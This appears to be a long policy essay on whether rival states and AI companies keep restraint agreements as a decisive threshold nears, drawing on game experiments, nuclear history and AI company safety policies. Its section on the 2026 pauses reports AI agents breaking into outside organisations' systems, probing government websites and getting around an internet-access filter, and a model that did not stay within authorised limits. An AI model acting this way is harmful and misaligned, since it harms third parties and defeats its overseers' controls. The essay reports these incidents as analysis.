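Real players reach this conclusion slowly. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one. Players tended to settle on cooperating until some late round, as long as the other player did too, and then cheating. As they replayed the whole game with new partners, the first betrayal came earlier. How much they cooperated at the beginning also depended on the payoffs and the number of rounds, which should not matter if everyone reasoned perfectly.

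Two governments approaching an AI threshold would probably play this game only once. Their inexperience might make an agreement last longer than backward induction suggests, although it would still be most likely to fail near the end. But the reward for cheating was the same in every round of these experiments. If the reward grew as the end approached, as it would near an advantage threshold, players would have more reason to cheat late and to fear that the other would cheat first.

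Patent-race experiments, including the two described earlier, do offer a prize for finishing first, but their players have no agreement to break. The results therefore suggest how hard rivals might race after a breach, but not whether any of them would commit one.

### Simulation games about advanced AI

In simulation games, people play governments and companies that can negotiate, spy or race as AI improves. A game can combine a prize for being first with a risk of disaster, which the laboratory experiments do not do.

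One of the longest-running simulation games is *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of organisers who ran 43 of these games over four years. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness. Races between the players were destabilising, cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The organisers came to see international cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

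These observations make it plausible that people who understand the danger would try to reach an agreement and then struggle to keep it. They are much weaker evidence about how often this would happen or how close to a threshold an agreement would break, because the facilitators were describing patterns they had noticed, and different groups of players faced different events.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used about 25 tabletop exercises to help write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence. In one ending the race continues, and in the other the leading company slows down. The writers chose these endings, so the endings don't show how often players in the exercises made either choice.

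The outcome of a simulation game can depend largely on its design. Players have good reason to race for automated research if the rules give the first team to achieve it an unbeatable lead, and good reason to stop if the rules make it likely to kill everyone. The designers have to choose one of these assumptions, or some mixture of them, before anybody plays.

The results also depend on who plays. People who volunteer for a game about AI risk probably worry about it more than most officials do, so they may be more willing to negotiate. But someone playing a head of government doesn't have to live with the consequences of a reckless gamble, and may race just to see what happens.

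A more informative exercise would run the same scenario many times and change only how far the teams are from the threshold. If teams that start two months away broke their agreements much more often than teams that start two years away, that would be direct evidence that the temptation grows as the threshold gets closer. The organisers would also have to vary what the players know, because a team that can read its distance in the rulebook does not face the uncertainty that a real government would.

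## Nuclear programmes that came close to a weapon

Governments have faced a threshold of this kind with nuclear weapons since 1945. Bombing a state that already has a nuclear weapon is far riskier than bombing one that is a year away from having it. If the timing arguments hold, rivals should attack a nuclear programme mostly when it is close to producing a weapon, and states should break nuclear agreements mostly when they are close to having one. The historical record gives some support to the first prediction and little to the second.

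### How often rivals attack, and when

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the first large statistical study of attacks on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons. It covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck such facilities or seriously considered doing so. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted it as serious consideration if cabinet members argued for a strike in private.

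Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that a state is more likely to attack another's nuclear programme if the two have fought before and if the target is highly authoritarian. He counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, nearly all during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway and the strikes by Iran and Iraq on each other's reactors in the 1980s. These findings help explain which states are attacked, but not why a rival attacks in one year rather than the next, because old enmities and systems of government change slowly.

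In Bas and Coe's model, a rival watches a programme and attacks when it seems close to success. They tested this timing on 22 episodes, treating a programme that had to start again, for example after an airstrike, as a new one. To judge how close each programme seemed, they used American intelligence estimates, and counted it as nearing success if the earliest date in the most likely range was no more than four years away. They added the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Israel's strike on Syria in 2007 to the older list of attacks, and left out strikes that served mainly as punishment.

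According to Chicago Policy Review, a preventive attack occurred in about 6% of cases when a nuclear programme seemed less than four years from success, and in 1.9% when success seemed further off. Leaders were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near, but they rarely carried one out.

The comparison of actual attacks depends on very few events. The review mentions 219 cases. If that is the whole sample, the two rates imply between 4 and 13 attacks, and reclassifying one or two could change the result substantially. Bas and Coe also count Iraq before 1981 and Syria before 2007 as far from success, so two of the best-known peacetime strikes go against their theory. They say that dropping the most doubtful cases does not alter their findings.

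American estimates may also differ from what Israel or another attacker believed, and officials who want a strike have a reason to describe the bomb as imminent. A cutoff of four years is too coarse to show whether the danger rises steeply in the last few months, as it should if the arguments about AI are right.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Iraq was still years from a weapon, because the reactor was not yet running and Iraq had no other way to get *fissile material*, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes in a bomb. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, nevertheless said that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs if Israel had not attacked.

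Israel struck Iraq's reactor early because its opportunity was about to end. Bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and Begin's government argued that no Israeli government could have attacked it then. A rival's last good chance to attack may therefore come long before the other side reaches the threshold.

Scholars disagree about what the raid achieved. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, though one that used a slower technical route. In the Gulf War, ten years after the raid, American aircraft missed some of Iraq's nuclear facilities, partly because the United States did not know they existed. Bas and Coe assume that Iraq would have obtained a bomb if that war had not interrupted its programme. Dan Reiter, who compared preventive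 attacks with diplomacy and deterrence, found that attacks generally fail to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

The Syrian case turned out better for the attacker. Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar before it was operational, and Syria bulldozed the remains. Few leaders condemned the strike.

### Iraq, 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over a weapons programme that no longer existed. American intelligence agencies had concluded in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. They thought it could have one within a year if it obtained fissile material abroad.

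Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) returned to Iraq in November 2002. By early March 2003 they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The US-led invasion began about two weeks later, and American investigators afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

The inspectors were right, but the American government did not trust their conclusion. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so a report that found no weapons programme could mean either that Iraq had none or that it had hidden one well. An AI agreement could face the same problem if one side had once concealed a training run.

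Fear of a nuclear Iraq was not the only motive. According to RAND, American leaders rewrote their security strategy after the attacks of September 2001 and promised to take opportunities to strike at potential adversaries. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, offers another explanation, that the costs of arming can make peace worse for both sides than a war. On this account, a state may attack to avoid the continuing cost of containing a rival, even if that rival is no closer to the threshold than before.

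### North Korea, 1994 to 2006

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. They contained enough plutonium for roughly five bombs, and American analysts suspected that the country already had enough for one or two. The United States prepared for a possible strike. William Perry, then secretary of defence, later said his government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". This crisis fits the prediction that rivals threaten force when a programme is close to a weapon.

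The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring, and in return the United States promised fuel oil at once and two power reactors later. The freeze held for eight years, but the fuel rods stayed in North Korea.

During those years North Korea also began secret work on uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb. The United States accused it of this in October 2002, and the deal collapsed within months. The oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and started to extract the plutonium. By mid-2003 it claimed to have finished. Each side blamed the other, and the promised reactors were years behind schedule.

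North Korea complied with the freeze for eight years, but nobody had removed the material, so the freeze gave only a few months of warning. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, with a yield of less than a kiloton.

The United States did not attack during those four years, when North Korean artillery could reach Seoul and American forces were busy in Iraq. American intelligence had also stopped expecting a threshold that an attack could keep North Korea from crossing. Bas and Coe report that, by 2001, the United States thought North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s, so they count 1995 to 2006 as a period when nobody thought it was nearing success. American estimates went from North Korea approaching a bomb to already having one, with no period in between when anyone could decide what to do.

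### Iran and breakout time as a policy measure

American officials negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran measured success mainly by breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the negotiations it was two or three months. The officials wanted to extend it to about a year, long enough to detect a breach and respond.

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the proportion, and most of the work comes early, when there is a lot of unwanted material to remove. The table uses the standard formula for this work.

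| Enrichment level | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|
| 3.67% | 73% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 60% | 98% |

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations. Reaching that level takes almost three quarters of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium, so the deal also limited Iran's stockpile and the number of its centrifuges.

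These limits were temporary. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could fall almost to zero after about 13 years, as Iran installed better centrifuges. Both sides therefore knew roughly when the temptation would return.

The United States left the deal first, when President Trump withdrew in May 2018. At that point Iran was still about a year from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, and the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Trump's reasons included Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, but he also objected to the deal's expiry dates. The withdrawal gives little support to the idea that states defect when they are close to the threshold, and somewhat more to the idea that they leave early because they foresee trouble later.

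Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then exceeded them in steps, reaching 60% enrichment in April 2021. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior American defence official, said that breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days. In the small model of states A and B, this change would raise the expected gain of cheating from 0 to about 92. Yet for the next two years Iran did not produce a stock of uranium enriched to 90%, and American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that it was not building a weapon.

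One explanation is that breakout time measures the wrong threshold. A bomb's worth of uranium does not protect a state until engineers have turned it into a working weapon, which could take Iran months or longer. Iran would have revealed its intentions at the start of that period and could have been attacked before it had a weapon. It may also have wanted to use its stockpile in negotiations.

Iran was attacked even though it had held off building a weapon. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could build a weapon within a year or perhaps a few months. The short breakout time made that claim plausible, but attacking had also become less risky for Israel, which had damaged Iran's air defences and weakened Iran's allies during the previous year.

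#### The position in December 2026

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also left outsiders knowing far less about the nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

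Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* notes that no inspector has verified the stockpile since then, and that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the lack of inspections to advance towards a weapon. Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with confidence, because that requires knowing how much uranium and how many centrifuges it still has.

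Iran formally declared the 2015 deal over in October 2025, as Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports. American and Israeli forces hit Iranian nuclear sites again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that autumn he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

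The United States and Iran reached an initial deal in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that, under the draft text, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. The deal soon broke down in a dispute over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

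Iran says inspectors can't return to the bombed sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's other conditions are met. According to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement and would keep up its naval blockade. The attacks may have lengthened the time Iran needs to build a bomb, but they have made it much harder to tell whether Iran has started building one.

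### When a few hidden weapons matter more

Disarmament creates a similar threshold, but states approach it by giving up weapons rather than building them. A few hidden nuclear weapons make no difference while two states each have thousands, but the same weapons could give a state that cheats a decisive advantage as the declared arsenals shrink.

Suppose A and B agree to keep the same number of weapons, and A secretly keeps 20 more. A could fire all its weapons at B's arsenal, each with an independent 90% chance of destroying the weapon it is aimed at.

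| Declared weapons on each side | Chance that A destroys all of B's without cheating | Chance with 20 hidden weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% |

Cutting the declared arsenals from 100 to 50 makes cheating only slightly more useful, but cutting them from 50 to 20 makes it much more useful. An agreement could work well through years of reductions and become dangerous near the end, even if neither side's intentions had changed. The table is based on the assumption that A knows where all of B's weapons are. If B could hide or move them, the danger would come later.

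Inspectors would struggle to rule out a hidden stock of 20 weapons. In 1996 the American Department of Energy published a history of its plutonium production, which showed a gap of 2.8 tonnes between its records and its measured stocks. That is enough for about 350 bombs at eight kilograms each. The department attributed the difference to causes such as measurement errors and material stuck in equipment. If a government can't account for its own plutonium more precisely than this, its rivals can't easily confirm that it has given up every weapon.

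The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962) that total disarmament would not remove the danger, because states would still know how to build nuclear weapons. The stability of a disarmed world would depend on how much a state could gain from a head start in rebuilding them. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he expected a dozen countries to keep plans for rapid rearmament, so that any serious crisis might start a race to rebuild. The first to succeed could then threaten or attack the rest.

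#### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed partly because of disagreement over who would be exposed while the agreement took effect. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

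Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards.

The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Even after complete disarmament, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, which Soviet scientists had not yet learned.

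The commission approved a version of Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. A better sequence of steps might not have saved it. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he may never have intended to stop.

### States that stopped short, and leaders who did not strike

Several states came close to being able to build a nuclear weapon but did not build one. Bell (2023) credits the United States with coercing or persuading West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Taiwan may have been only a year or two from being able to build a bomb in January 1988, when a senior nuclear scientist who had been spying for the CIA left for America. The United States then made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. Taiwan depended on American arms and support,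 so it had much more to lose by defying the United States than a rival superpower would.

Japan has for decades had the plutonium and the engineers to build a bomb. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and then waited 24 years before testing again. Both countries stayed close to a threshold for a long time, so the temptation to cross one does not always grow until it becomes irresistible. For Japan, the American alliance provides much of the protection that a bomb would bring. A party to an AI agreement may also hold back near a threshold if it already feels safe.

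Rivals have also chosen not to attack on many occasions. President Kennedy considered destroying China's nuclear plants, even with small nuclear weapons, but the United States did not strike, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Fuhrmann recounts that Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear plant, and the United States did not agree. South Africa later built six bombs and then dismantled them. Bélanger (2018) observes that the United States has seldom responded to proliferation with preventive attacks, even though a new nuclear power shifts the balance of power so much.

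Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) found that states often don't attack while they have a temporary advantage. Germany had its best chance of winning a European war in 1905, when defeat by Japan and a revolution had crippled Russia, but it stayed at peace. The United States had a large nuclear lead over the Soviet Union during the 1950s and never used it to start a war.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that American leaders took this window more seriously than they admitted in public. In 1950 the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about five, and many officers and officials discussed a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered privately whether a duty to future generations might require such a war, but his government formally rejected the idea in 1954. Trachtenberg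 also argues that the changing balance affected how much risk the United States was willing to take in other disputes. A closing window may therefore make a state more aggressive even if it never attacks.

It can be hard to tell a serious plan from a bluff. During the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict, a journalist with links to the KGB wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet missiles were aimed at Chinese nuclear sites. Fuhrmann counts this crisis as a case in which a government seriously considered a strike. Perkovich (2026) interprets the article as an attempt to pressure China, and cites a study that found no evidence that Moscow had seriously considered a nuclear strike. Some of the other cases that the statistics count as "serious consideration" may also have been attempts to bargain.

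### How far the comparison with AI holds

Large AI projects, like nuclear programmes, need big facilities that satellites can see. But a trained model is easier to save from an attack than enriched uranium. Iran may have kept its uranium by storing it in tunnels. An AI company could copy its model to a few disks in another country, and a rival that destroyed the data centre would still have to find every copy.

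Nuclear thresholds are also easier to define than AI thresholds. Physicists know roughly how much fissile material a bomb needs, and seismic stations around the world can detect a test. But only weeks before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American intelligence thought the most likely date was 1953. Governments trying to predict when someone will cross an AI threshold have no comparable material to measure, and the crossing would not cause an explosion they could detect.

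Civilian use complicates both kinds of agreement. France supplied Osirak for peaceful purposes, with IAEA safeguards, and Israel bombed it anyway. But a country can run nuclear power stations for decades without getting any closer to a bomb, as Japan has done. Commercial AI research keeps moving closer to a capability threshold, because companies improve their products by making their models more capable. States stopped short of nuclear weapons by leaving one kind of work undone, but a state that wanted to stay just short of an AI threshold would have to hold back research that its companies were already using in the products they sell.

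## AI companies and governments as automated research came closer, 2023 to 2026

AI companies promised the most restraint when dangerous capabilities still looked distant. They weakened several of these promises before reaching those capabilities. In 2026 they paused some of their work after their own systems broke into other organisations' computers. The American and Chinese governments began to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, but by late November 2026 they had announced no limit on its development.

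### Promises made while the thresholds looked distant

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company promised to "pause the scaling" or delay the release of new models if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. "Scaling" included better algorithms, which a compute cap does not limit, as well as more computing.

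The company said it would arrange its finances to afford a pause. It said it might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. It ruled out loosening them in response to other companies' dangerous models, because that could start a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic also left a margin for error. It designed its tests to give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger, and it planned to test after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the expected danger level. The margin would work only if Anthropic's estimate of that danger level was roughly right.

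Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, describes this promise as unilateral and says the company would like all leading developers to adopt such a policy.

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in which it promised to stop developing any model whose risk it still rated "critical" after adding safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 11 companies besides Anthropic eventually adopted policies of this kind.

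At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. The commitments were closer to an agreement between rivals than a single company's policy was, but each company chose its own limits, and no company gained the power to inspect or punish the others.

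These promises were easy to keep at first. Anthropic did not think Claude 2, its best model in 2023, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It expected its stricter safeguards to start constraining it in a year or two.

### Revisions before the first threshold

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company altered along the way:

- In October 2024 it extended the longest gap between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. It said that frequent tests had crowded out thorough ones, and that nobody yet knew how large the margin should be.
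- In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define each new danger level before reaching the one below. It said dangerous capabilities did not fall naturally into such levels.
- On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It said the dangers at that level did not depend much on such thefts.

That same month, Anthropic first applied the new level to a model. It had therefore made the last two changes just before the rules would have started to constrain it, which is when a party tempted to escape them would act. But people also learn most about a rule when they have to apply it, and Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change.

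Anthropic also kept its main promise at this point. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic built filters to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and later said the cost had been reasonable. The episode is evidence that a company will keep a promise near a capability threshold when it can afford to.

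### What to do about a careless rival

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to confirm what the rival has done, announce its own change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

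Suppose the strength of safeguards is rated from 0 to 10. If OpenAI is at 8 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards at 2, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 2, provided it met the other conditions. If every company adopted the same clause, the company with the weakest safeguards would set the minimum for all the others.

OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce the risk. This is a good argument about misuse, because if anyone can already download a model that helps make a pathogen, a second company protects few people by making its own model refuse. The argument is weaker when the risk is losing control of AI, since two badly supervised research systems are more dangerous than one.

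Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its promise to delay development now depends on its rivals.

| Anthropic's position if it lacks adequate safeguards | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
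|---|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | Pause or delay | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Every close rival can show that its own AI is safe | Pause or delay | Delay until it matches their safety |
| A close rival is less careful | Pause or delay | No promise to delay |

When Anthropic is ahead, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it were five months ahead and considered any lead over two months significant, it could delay for three months before a rival that kept working cut its lead to two.

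The promise to match careful rivals applies only if there is strong evidence about all of them. If there were four close rivals, and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to show that its AI was safe, the promise would apply only 41% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies.

#### Why Anthropic gave up the unconditional pledge

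Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for its new policy. Tests had not clearly shown whether its models had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking others to act. It had also hoped governments would respond as the dangers became clear, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

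The main argument in the policy itself was that if a careful company paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Semafor reported that a board member described the new approach as more flexible than tying themselves to the mast.

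In 2023 Anthropic promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. In 2026 it moved close to the stag-hunt strategy of holding back only if they do. It may have changed because it no longer expected other companies to follow its example, even if it did not want the prize any more than before. The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 still included the appendix on competitors.

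In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced the change openly. But a rival deciding whether to rely on such a promise would have learned that the company making it could withdraw it within three years.

Anthropic gave up the pledge well before its research was mostly automated. According to the company's later figures, Claude led less than 1% of its AI research in February 2026. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". Its decision resembles the early defection of rivals who foresee a temptation more than a last-minute breach, though Anthropic announced the decision and so gained no secret head start.

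#### Two definitions of automated research

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they defined it differently. Anthropic's threshold applies when a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. OpenAI's "Critical" level applies when AI makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, or when OpenAI has a superhuman AI research scientist.

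A model that made research three times as fast could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without crossing OpenAI's, although the two companies compare over different periods. If a model crosses OpenAI's threshold, the company has to "halt further development" under its 2025 framework until it has specified adequate safeguards. For its own threshold, Anthropic promises tighter security, thorough records of its AI development and an outside review, but a delay only in the cases described above.

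### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that Astra, a different, unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

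OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped *reinforcement learning* (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and suspended many experiments with Astra until they met stricter security rules.

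Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring also needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The pause was the first real test of OpenAI's promise to halt development at a Critical level. The company said on 7 August that Astra might have reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, confirmed that it had and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August. The company slowed down as it had said it would, but the halt lasted only weeks, some work on Astra continued under tighter controls, and OpenAI itself decided when the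 safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic had a similar problem. It disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again after an agent in training got around a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The company stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. AP linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

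On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

In all these cases, the companies were reacting to what their own systems had done or might do. A company whose agents attack other organisations can lose customers and face lawsuits, so it would have reason to stop them even if it had no rivals. The best-documented pause also did little to weaken OpenAI's competitive position. If OpenAI had been six months ahead of its nearest rival, pausing for two weeks would have shortened its lead by about 8%, and by less if the rival was pausing too.

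### Calls to slow down together

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was published in July 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

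The news agency ANI reported the replies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

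Rivals thus matched the step that left them free to develop AI as fast as before. Coordinating the pace would have required each company to give something up, but a chief executive can endorse coordination without giving anything up as long as nobody has proposed a specific limit. The evaluators could still matter later if the companies let them share what they see, because that would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

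On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to AP, he promised around the same time never to "stifle" AI.

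The accord does not limit how capable a model can be or how fast a company can develop it. An auditor could catch a company that broke its own safety policy, but the company could rewrite the policy first, as Anthropic did in February. The accord also includes no Chinese company, so American companies still fear that a foreign rival will overtake them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before the end of November. At their September meeting in Washington they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also agreed to hold talks that American officials call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

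The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but said neither side should have illusions about their differences.

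A warning channel could help keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would do much less to expose a secret breach of an agreement, because the government breaking the agreement would decide what to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

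Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control.

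A rule about military decisions limits how states use AI and leaves them free to develop it. Either state could train as powerful a model as it liked and still comply, as long as a person gave the orders. The rule would also be hard to check, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or approved a machine's choice without thinking.

Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change from his position in September, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20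 summit in Miami in December.

Meanwhile, the United States was trying to keep its lead. On 16 November it announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rules took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures.

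Trump also said he wanted to sell China only older chips, and that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether American warnings about AI were sincere or meant to slow China down. Limits on chips could be part of a restraint agreement if they applied to both sides, but these applied only to China, which was behind.

### Whether the prize or the accidents explain the record

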